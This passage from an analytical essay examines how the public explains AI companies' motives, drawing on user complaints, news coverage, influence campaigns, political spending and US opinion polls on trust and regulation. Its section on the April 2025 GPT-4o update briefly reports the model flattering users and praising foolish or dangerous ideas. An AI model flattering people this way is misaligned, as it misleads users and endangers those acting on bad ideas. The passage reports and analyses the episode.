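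The confirmed cases are also a biased sample. Companies publish explanations when they find a fault, while unfounded complaints usually fade without one. A chatbot can seem to get worse because the novelty has worn off, its user has moved on to harder tasks, or chance produced several bad answers in a row. The Claude cases show that users can detect a real decline before the company does, but not how often users report a decline that never happened.

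### The flattering update and the loss of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising foolish or dangerous ideas. Many inferred that OpenAI had made it flattering to keep them talking. The company withdrew the update within days. It said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that some of its testers had felt something was off before the release.

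This disclosure supports the users who had blamed the training process. A weaker version of the engagement theory is still plausible, though, because the company chose to train on what pleased users, and it released the update despite its testers' doubts after other tests suggested that users liked it.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users found GPT-5 colder and its answers shorter, and some who had grown attached to GPT-4o described the change as losing a friend. Many users inferred that OpenAI wanted to save money. OpenAI said publicly that the new system sent each question to a faster or a more thorough model depending on its difficulty. This switching could save computing power when it worked, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a fault in it, which users had noticed, made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent on its first day.

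OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is a reason not to treat the protesters as typical users, but the figure understates demand because most people use ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose GPT-4o.

### Rumours about training on private data

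Some users base their theories on changes to a company's terms of service, which they can read for themselves. In August 2023, customers of the video-call company Zoom noticed that its terms gave it broad rights to use their content, including for machine learning. Many concluded that Zoom was training AI on their private calls. The company replied that it didn't use customers' audio, video or chats to train AI without their consent, and then rewrote the terms to say so.

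The customers had read the terms correctly, but a company with the right to use data isn't necessarily using it. Lawyers often write such clauses broadly to cover anything the firm might later want to do. Objecting was still sensible, since the clause would have allowed the practice whatever Zoom intended at the time.

The alarming explanation is sometimes correct. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained its models on ordinary consumers' chats by default, announced that it would do so unless people opted out. It said the data would help improve its models and safeguards. Someone who believed that AI companies want their customers' conversations would have been right in this case, though it doesn't follow that Claude exists to collect them, as the data theory holds. Customers can read the terms and change the setting, but they can't inspect the training data to check whether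 the company has respected their choice.

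## Explanations supplied by news coverage and political campaigns

Unlike the Claude users who suspected Anthropic of saving money, many people explain AI companies' actions without having used the companies' products. They often get their explanations from journalists or political groups. An article can report a company's announcement and give the motive for it in the same paragraph, so readers don't have to infer one themselves.

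Readers could not have tried Claude Mythos, for example, because Anthropic announced in 2026 that the model was too dangerous to release to the public. On 6 May, Brian Phillips wrote in The Ringer, a sports and culture site, that the AI industry had always made "wildly overwrought claims", many of them about how destructive its products could be. He added that companies had called products too dangerous to release before. Ford's chief executive, by contrast, doesn't frighten people about a new pickup truck. Naureckas (2026) repeated the argument for the media criticism group FAIR and called it plausible, and the website ScheerPost had also published his article by 13 May.

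The theory appeared in three places within a week, but it was still one writer's argument, and a reader who saw it twice could easily think it had two sources. A record of exaggerated warnings is a good reason to doubt the next one, but it doesn't show that the companies exaggerated on purpose, since engineers who were frightened and mistaken would leave the same record.

When Ford issues a recall notice for its trucks, few people wonder what it hopes to gain, because the law requires the notice. The essay in Quanta Magazine says AI companies present system cards as if they were legally required, like the list of side effects in a drug commercial, although the companies publish them voluntarily. If a law required these disclosures, people would have less reason to look for a hidden motive.

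According to the same essay, frightening stories about AI also spread by repetition. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold OpenAI's account of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA almost exactly as the company had published it, so his version also left out the human prompts.

### Who speaks in AI news, and in what tone

Companies have long supplied much of the material for AI news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of UK coverage, in which nearly 60% of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. An analysis published by Tech Policy Press found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times AI stories from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. These figures don't show that industry's share of sources rose,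 because one covers several British outlets and the other a single American newspaper. Quoting a company also doesn't imply approval, since a reporter investigating a company will usually quote its denial.

The choice of speakers seems to affect the tone of news coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen, 2026) analyses 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The coverage was mostly cautious and concentrated on everyday uses, but it was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Corvinus University dates the articles to the year before generative AI's breakthrough. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) argues that prominent technology figures and a media frenzy together built up the hype around ChatGPT.

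*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often news stories mention motives. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence and then in two or three keywords. Keywords such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed" were more typical of North American AI stories, while "progress" and "collaboration" were more typical of those from the other regions.

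Piper and Pearman's comparison shows which words are unusually common in North America, but not how many stories have a moral about greed. Such a story probably attributes someone's behavior to greed, but the comparison doesn't identify whose. A story about a fraudster using deepfakes could have the same moral as one about OpenAI. The two models also agreed only loosely on keywords, although human raters judged most of the keywords relevant.

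Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. North American articles on other subjects were also more often negative, at 40.8% compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. North American outlets were therefore less negative about AI than about the rest of the news.

North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5.0 points once the researchers controlled for negative tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because warnings are inherently negative. Still, a reader in Toronto who often sees news coverage that is suspicious of AI companies may be seeing regional journalistic habits as much as a judgement about those companies.

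Coverage of AI in health is more favourable. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. Most were positive, and most described single cases without discussing wider consequences. When they mentioned a risk, it was usually wrong information. Material on TikTok and Reddit, most of it by ordinary people, mentioned risk least. People who hear about AI mainly through stories like these probably have little reason to think about a company's motives.

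*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that journalists writing in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for the ethical problems of generative AI to society more often than to individuals. A journalist can hold an industry responsible for a harm without suggesting that anyone in it intended the harm.

Most AI coverage comes from established outlets, at least in Europe. A report by the JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles on generative AI from mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025, and only 4,813 from sources that fact-checkers and disinformation experts identify as frequent spreaders of false information. The count doesn't show how many people read each article, and a single popular post can reach more people than hundreds of news stories.

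If warnings are advertising, they had not brought Anthropic much press attention by 2025. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that, in 12,000 articles from that year, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic received 4%. Anthropic's coverage was also not substantially more positive than its rivals', despite its emphasis on safety. Carma sells media monitoring, and press coverage is a poor measure of sales. Advertising can also fail, so these results are stronger evidence that such a strategy did not work than that it did not exist.

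### What the companies' own documents give critics

Critics also use what the companies publish. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "responsibility" and "accountability", and started from the top 25 results for each company. About half of the documents were updates, such as announcements of a new policy or committee, and most of the others were opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that examines how language creates and maintains power.

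The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. Google, for instance, promised to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without making clear who would face consequences if its AI hurt someone. The researchers searched for both words, so the search terms don't explain this contrast.

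Someone who believes the regulatory capture theory could also cite these documents. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law because the wrong rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". When OpenAI set up a committee to make safety recommendations, its chief executive was a member. OpenAI's charter says that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, which critics can read as an excuse for racing.

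Most of these statements also fit more charitable motives. Anthropic explained that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the ones needed to prevent a catastrophe. A company might well write that because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted weak rules.

Google also wrote that letting companies alone set the standards for some contentious uses of AI would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as Google treating those uses as exceptions in order to reinforce its authority over everything else. They may be right, but their interpretation can't be tested if claiming authority and declining it would both count as bids for authority.

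De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise. They studied no internal documents, so they can show how the companies present themselves but not what company leaders privately want. They also didn't ask readers what they took from the documents they studied, which few members of the public are likely to have read. Journalists and campaigners probably pass on the parts that suit their argument.

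### Accusations against the people who warn

In September 2026, people outside AI companies who warn about the technology were also accused of having hidden motives. Many of these accusations followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee whose Twitter (now X) thread about leaving drew 173 million views. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media, Pinsker (2026) described "AI doomerism" as a psyop, or covert operation to manipulate the public.

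The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, argues in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that AI safety is developing as the "censorship industry" did, with partisan experts using talk of safety to gain control over technology. It notes that some people in AI safety used to work on countering disinformation, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half its funding from the US government.

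Even if all those connections are real, they don't show that anyone at METR wants to censor people. The theory's villains and their motive come from an older dispute about social media, so readers who already believed in a censorship industry needed very little new evidence to accept that AI safety was part of it.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading such accusations. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the accusations. He then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism (a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety) a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary.

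Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but Johnston found that each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. He thinks an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development also helped draw attention to METR.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for them. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House; and two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily. A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismissed fears about safety as industry hype.

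Johnston is a participant in this dispute because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. He wrote that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", but he accepts that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve scrutiny too.

Because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the accusations, his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because posts on almost any AI topic would have increased after a thread with 173 million views. To show that the attacks grew unusually fast, he would need to compare them with other AI discussion. People with similar interests can also react to the same news without coordinating. Johnston does show that prominent accounts with a stake in avoiding regulation promoted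 these theories, which matters even if all the posts were sincere.

Evidence of payment is more direct in other campaigns. In November 2026, Model Republic, which also published Johnston's analysis, reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that companies or groups had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X. The influencers shared articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named the group Build American AI. According to Obsolete, the same group offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, but she reported the offer in WIRED instead.

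### Money on both sides

Groups that warn about AI have large budgets too. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic gave the group $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

Gage's guide describes three networks that spent money on the US elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums:

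| Network | Main donors | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that overrides state laws on AI |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit); Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI companies |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money politically toxic |

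By 6 November, super PACs on the first side had spent $27.9 million, and those in the other two networks had together spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes spending by the third network, which mainly objects to who controls AI, so it doesn't measure spending on warnings about catastrophe. Super PACs also spend money to support or attack candidates, which is different from persuading people that a company or a safety group has a hidden motive. The totals exclude undisclosed payments to influencers.

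It is hard to attribute either campaign to "the AI industry" because its donors are on both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the network that opposes state regulation, while Anthropic funded the one that supports binding rules. Critics can make the warnings look like a corporate project by mentioning only Anthropic's $40 million, or do the same to the backlash by mentioning only Brockman.

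A company might donate in support of stricter rules because it expects them to burden its rivals more than itself, so Anthropic's donation isn't necessarily a costly signal of sincerity. The donation would be better evidence if the rules Anthropic supported clearly cost it more than they cost its competitors.

### Whether readers adopt what they read

A content analysis can show that an explanation was available to readers, but not that they believed it. Someone who reads that AI warnings are marketing may disagree, or may already have thought so. Readers also choose their sources. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a comparison that found left-leaning newspapers more likely to focus on fairness and inequality, and centre-right ones on competitiveness and national leadership. If their readers hold different views of AI companies, the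 newspapers may have caused the difference or attracted people who already held those views.

Zhou and colleagues quote the classic statement that the press is often unsuccessful at telling people what to think but "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. The events of September 2026 fit the second half of that statement. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI gained more importance for the public in one week than in the previous year. People were paying more attention, but they could have concluded either that Coxon was honest or that he was part of a campaign.

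The review also cites a 2024 finding that following AI news could generate both trust and fear. This combination would be hard to detect in a survey that only asked whether people felt positive or negative about AI.

Existing opinion may explain which messages spread. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones, starting with AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, when there was little public backlash for his warning to draw on. In February and March 2026, trackers including Gallup found that opinion on data centres had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who were already annoyed with the industry. A handful of resignations is too few to separate that explanation from others, such as the wording of his thread. Obsolete also argues against crediting a hidden campaign, on the grounds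 that if money could buy more than 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image.

Researchers could test whether news coverage spreads explanations of companies' motives by randomly assigning people to read the same report of a company's warning with or without a paragraph attributing the warning to marketing. They would then ask participants why the company gave the warning, and ask again some weeks later. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could check whether people who saw such articles in ordinary life changed their explanations afterwards. The effect would probably be smaller among regular chatbot users, who can compare an article with their own experience.

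## Surveys of trust, support for regulation and use of AI

Interviews, online posts and news articles can show which explanations of AI companies' conduct people encounter, but measuring how many people accept them requires representative surveys, whose samples match the whole population. Most such surveys from 2026 asked whether people trust the companies, and few asked why people think the companies act as they do.

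### How many people distrust the companies

Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Even more (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full range of answers, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points:

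| Confidence | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | In the US government to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 5% |
| Some | 25% | 20% |
| Not too much | 38% | 41% |
| None | 21% | 26% |
| Not sure | 6% | 7% |

The headline figure depends on how Pew groups the answers. If Pew counted "some" as a lack of confidence, the figure for companies would be 84%.

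The question also covers US companies that use AI but don't develop it, such as a bank that uses it to screen loan applications, so some respondents may not have been thinking of OpenAI or Anthropic. Others may think a company is careless or incompetent without having any theory about its motives.

The overall share of people who lacked confidence in companies was unchanged at 59%, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Lack of confidence in the government also fell among Republicans, from 70% to 61%, and rose among Democrats, from 54% to 74%, after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Some of the change in trust in companies may therefore have more to do with party politics than with anything the companies did.

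Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the people in charge of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This is higher than Pew's 59%, and the gap could reflect the wording, the timing or both. People may judge executives more harshly than "U.S. companies" in general, and the Quinnipiac poll came out a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic.

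Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell from 30% to 20% among those aged 18 to 29 and from 41% to 35% among Republicans. The decline among Republicans seems to contradict Pew, but Pew compared 2026 with 2024, and Republicans may have become more trusting after 2024 and then lost some of that trust.

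Another Quinnipiac result comes closer to measuring beliefs about motives. OODA Loop's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites it as showing that only 5% of Americans think the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. People can think that AI companies don't represent them without thinking that the companies lie.

### Distrusting a company and disbelieving its warnings

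Many people distrust the leaders of AI companies but still believe that AI is dangerous. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents distrusted those leaders, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since only 26% did not distrust the leaders, at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned.

Some people may distrust an AI company because they believe its warnings. If its leaders say their product might kill everyone but keep building it, a listener who believes them may conclude that they are reckless. A pollster who asks only about trust can't distinguish this listener from one who thinks the leaders invented the danger.

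Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 that covered the advertising theory. He reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" that it could.

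The advertising theory therefore seems to be a minority view, and much less common than distrust of the companies' leaders. But Landymore paraphrases the question without giving its wording or the other answer options, and both could affect the result considerably. Someone who thinks the warnings are both sincere and useful as marketing might choose "marketing stunt" if the only alternative was that the leaders were sincere, but not if "both" was an option.

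Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". His figures show that many people believe in the danger, but not that they got the belief from AI leaders. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, mentioned the film *Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI. Only 22% of respondents rated the risk as very small or nonexistent, so at least some of the 26% who called the warnings marketing did not dismiss the danger.

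The number of people who seem to fear extinction varies greatly between polls:

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026, as Landymore reports it | There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
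| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, on technology in general | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |

The third result, from a survey of 1,770 adults, comes from the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the fourth comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*. YouGov's question about any technology covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, yet it has the lowest figure, possibly because YouGov asked about a technology that *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that *could potentially threaten* it. The polls were also taken at different times, so the differences aren't due to wording alone.

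### Support for rules

Support for regulating AI is broad in every US poll that asks about it, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed.

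The 86% is stronger evidence of support than a general question about "regulation" would provide, because respondents had to accept slower development. But that is a vague drawback for people who expect little from AI, and the question doesn't specify who would write the standards. Respondents could imagine scientists, engineers or a federal agency, and support might fall once a law named one of them.

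Most people in the Quinnipiac poll also wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Of four options, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac's option to slow down probably attracted some people who would otherwise have chosen to stop.

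In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

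Two surveys asked directly whether there is too little AI regulation, and their results differ by 27 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults from 16 June to 19 July 2026. It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI, cites a 2025 survey across all 50 states in which 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far.

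Annenberg's question was about what the government had done so far, while the 2025 survey's was about what people expected it to do. More than a third of respondents in the 2025 survey were not sure, compared with 1% in Annenberg's. Many people probably have only a weak opinion about AI regulation, which they give when pressed but withhold when "not sure" is an easy choice. A politician who relies on the 68% may find that some of those supporters know little about any particular bill.

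### Do people who distrust companies want more rules?

It would be natural for people who distrust AI companies to want the government to restrain them. The totals in Quinnipiac's September poll seem to support this, since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders and 86% wanted independent standards. But these totals are consistent with very different relationships between the two views:

| Possible pattern | Support among the 74% who distrust the leaders | Support among the other 26% |
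|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people support standards as little as the totals allow | 81% | 100% |
| Distrust makes no difference | 86% | 86% |
| Distrustful people support standards as much as the totals allow | 100% | 46% |

In the first pattern, all of the 26% who don't distrust the leaders support standards. The remaining 60 percentage points of support must come from the 74% who do distrust them, so 81% of that group supports standards. Most people who distrust the leaders must therefore support the standards, whichever pattern is correct, but only individual answers would show whether they are more or less likely to do so than everyone else.

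Party differences are weak evidence that distrust of AI companies may increase support for regulation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in companies in Pew's February survey (65% to 53%), and more likely to say in Annenberg's summer survey that the government had done too little (80% to 58%). However, Democrats tend to favour regulation of business in general, and in 2026 they were judging a Republican administration. Either could explain the gap in the Annenberg survey even if distrust of AI companies had no effect.

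Annenberg also found that 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The two groups differed much more about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, which 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expected to be negative. Many heavy users therefore want more regulation even though they don't expect AI's effect to be negative.

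Distrust of government could weaken the link between distrust of companies and support for rules. People who hold the regulatory capture theory may expect a new law to serve the largest companies, and others may think officials don't understand AI well enough to regulate it. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 26% of adults in Pew's survey lacked confidence in both companies and the government, and the true figure is probably much higher.

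So far, however, distrust of government has not turned most people against regulation. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, but 80% of Democrats still thought it had done too little. These views are consistent if people distrust the government because it isn't regulating AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press about Trump's opposition to regulation, saying that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want".

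Distrust may affect who people want to write AI rules more than whether they want rules. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement, but they disagreed about who should oversee it. The technology industry was the most popular single choice, at 28%, but state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%) together had 61%. This disagreement could divide supporters of regulation over specific bills.

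To properly test the link between trust in AI companies and support for regulation, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, and about their trust in government. They could then compare support for regulation among respondents of the same party who trust the government equally but differ in how much they trust AI companies. Repeating the comparison among people with high and low trust in government would show whether the link is weaker among those who distrust both the companies and the government.

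Trends in the totals are a poor substitute for such an analysis. Suppose that 50 of 100 people distrust AI companies and 50 want more rules, and that a year later both numbers have risen to 60. These increases would not show that distrust led more people to want rules. The ten people who lost trust may have wanted rules all along, and the ten who changed their minds about rules may still trust the companies. Even if the same ten people changed both views, a single event such as Coxon's resignation could have caused both changes.

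A panel survey can distinguish some of these cases. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in the summer. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share who believed government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. So the public was not simply becoming more hostile to everything connected with AI. Annenberg's published questions don't cover trust in AI companies, but a panel survey that did could show whether people who lose trust later come to want more rules.

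### Trust in government in other countries

Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among 30 countries in a survey by the polling company Ipsos, cited by Stanford HAI. The survey covered 23,216 adults and ran from 21 March to 4 April 2025. The average across countries was 54%. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), while Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were close to the United States.

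Even the American figure varies with the question. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 25% had at least some confidence that it would do so. Opinion may have shifted for political reasons, but the February survey also offered different answer options, including two for low confidence. Small differences between countries in such surveys mean little, though a gap of 50 points between Singapore and the United States is too large to be due to wording alone.

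Other questions make regulation look much less popular. Stanford HAI also cites a survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% of people worldwide said it was more important to use AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, while 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. The second option concerns industries that AI might disrupt, not people it might harm, so someone who chose the first could still want safety tests for new models. Google also has a commercial interest in how the public answers.

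These results are about governments, so they don't show whether distrust of AI companies is equally high elsewhere. American findings about companies may not apply in a country where most people expect the government to keep companies under control.

### Use has grown without trust

In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while the share lacking confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%. This suggests that distrust of the companies does not strongly discourage people from using their products.

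The two figures for use aren't strictly comparable, because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one. The older wording counted people who had tried ChatGPT once and given up, while the newer wording probably leaves many of them out, so the real growth may be larger than 16 points.

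Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March 2026. It found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

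Growth in AI use may not have continued through 2026. In Annenberg's survey, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%. Annenberg asked about using or interacting with any AI, not just chatbots, and people don't always know when they are doing so. It tested other changes for statistical significance, but not the changes in use.

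If 59% of adults lack confidence in companies and 49% use chatbots, at least 8% must do both, or about one in six users. The real share is probably much larger. In the Yahoo News survey that SmarterArticles describes, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and a majority of all respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still think its maker is building something terrible. Some users who distrust the companies may be resigned, like people who accept data collection because resistance seems useless, but Pew's questions don't distinguish resignation from contentment.

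Comparisons between groups also suggest distrust has a limited effect on use. Pew's survey found a 12-point gap between the parties, but 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans told Annenberg in the summer that they had not used AI in the past month. Young adults were less trusting than average in Gallup's survey, but 66% of people aged 18 to 29 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Young people have other reasons to use chatbots, such as schoolwork, so distrust may still deter some of them.

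For the same reason, the fact that use rose while distrust stayed level doesn't prove that distrust has no effect. ChatGPT became better and more familiar between 2024 and 2026, and employers began to encourage their staff to use AI. These changes may have increased use more than distrust reduced it. Use might have reached 55% or 60% without the distrust.

### Why some people don't use chatbots

Pew asked the 2,502 people in its February survey who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. The results appear in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*:

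| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Distrust of the companies wasn't among the five options, so the table can't show how often it keeps people from using AI. The closest option is concern about personal information. Someone who chose it may hold the data theory and worry about how a company will use their data, or may trust the company's intentions but fear that hackers will steal the data. Concern about accuracy is a judgement of the product and doesn't depend on what someone thinks of the company.

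Asking people for their reasons can also exaggerate how much those reasons matter. Respondents could name as many as they liked, so someone who has never felt any need for a chatbot may also cite privacy. That person wouldn't necessarily start using one if the privacy problem were solved. Two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said it was not at all likely.

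People who boycott one company are even harder to find in these figures. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude in protest is still a chatbot user, so overall use stays the same. The share of people who use each product is the best place to look for a boycott. In Pew's surveys, 34% of adults had used ChatGPT in early 2025 and 44% used it in February 2026, though the question wording again changed. By then, any users OpenAI had lost to a boycott were outnumbered by new ones. During the complaints about Claude Code later that spring, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, but mainly because they were unhappy with the product and with how Anthropic had answered them, rather than because of the company's motives.

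### Does trust lead people to use AI?

Trust in AI's answers is higher among people who use it more. NORC surveyed 1,090 US adults from 7 to 9 November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. The report concludes that familiarity seems to build confidence and that trust and use reinforce each other.

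The NORC survey can't establish that using AI builds trust, because it measured trust only once. People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it, and those who got bad answers may have stopped. Education could also increase both use and trust, since people with a degree were more likely to use AI and to trust it. Between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls, use of AI grew but trust in its answers hardly changed. If using AI reliably built trust, that growth should have raised trust, unless something else was reducing it.

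Trusting a chatbot's answers is also different from trusting the company that makes it. A daily user has seen hundreds of answers and can check some of them, but has learned little from them about why OpenAI publishes warnings or what it wants from Congress.

Trust in AI also tends to be higher in countries where more employees use it. Stanford HAI cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half of employees used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

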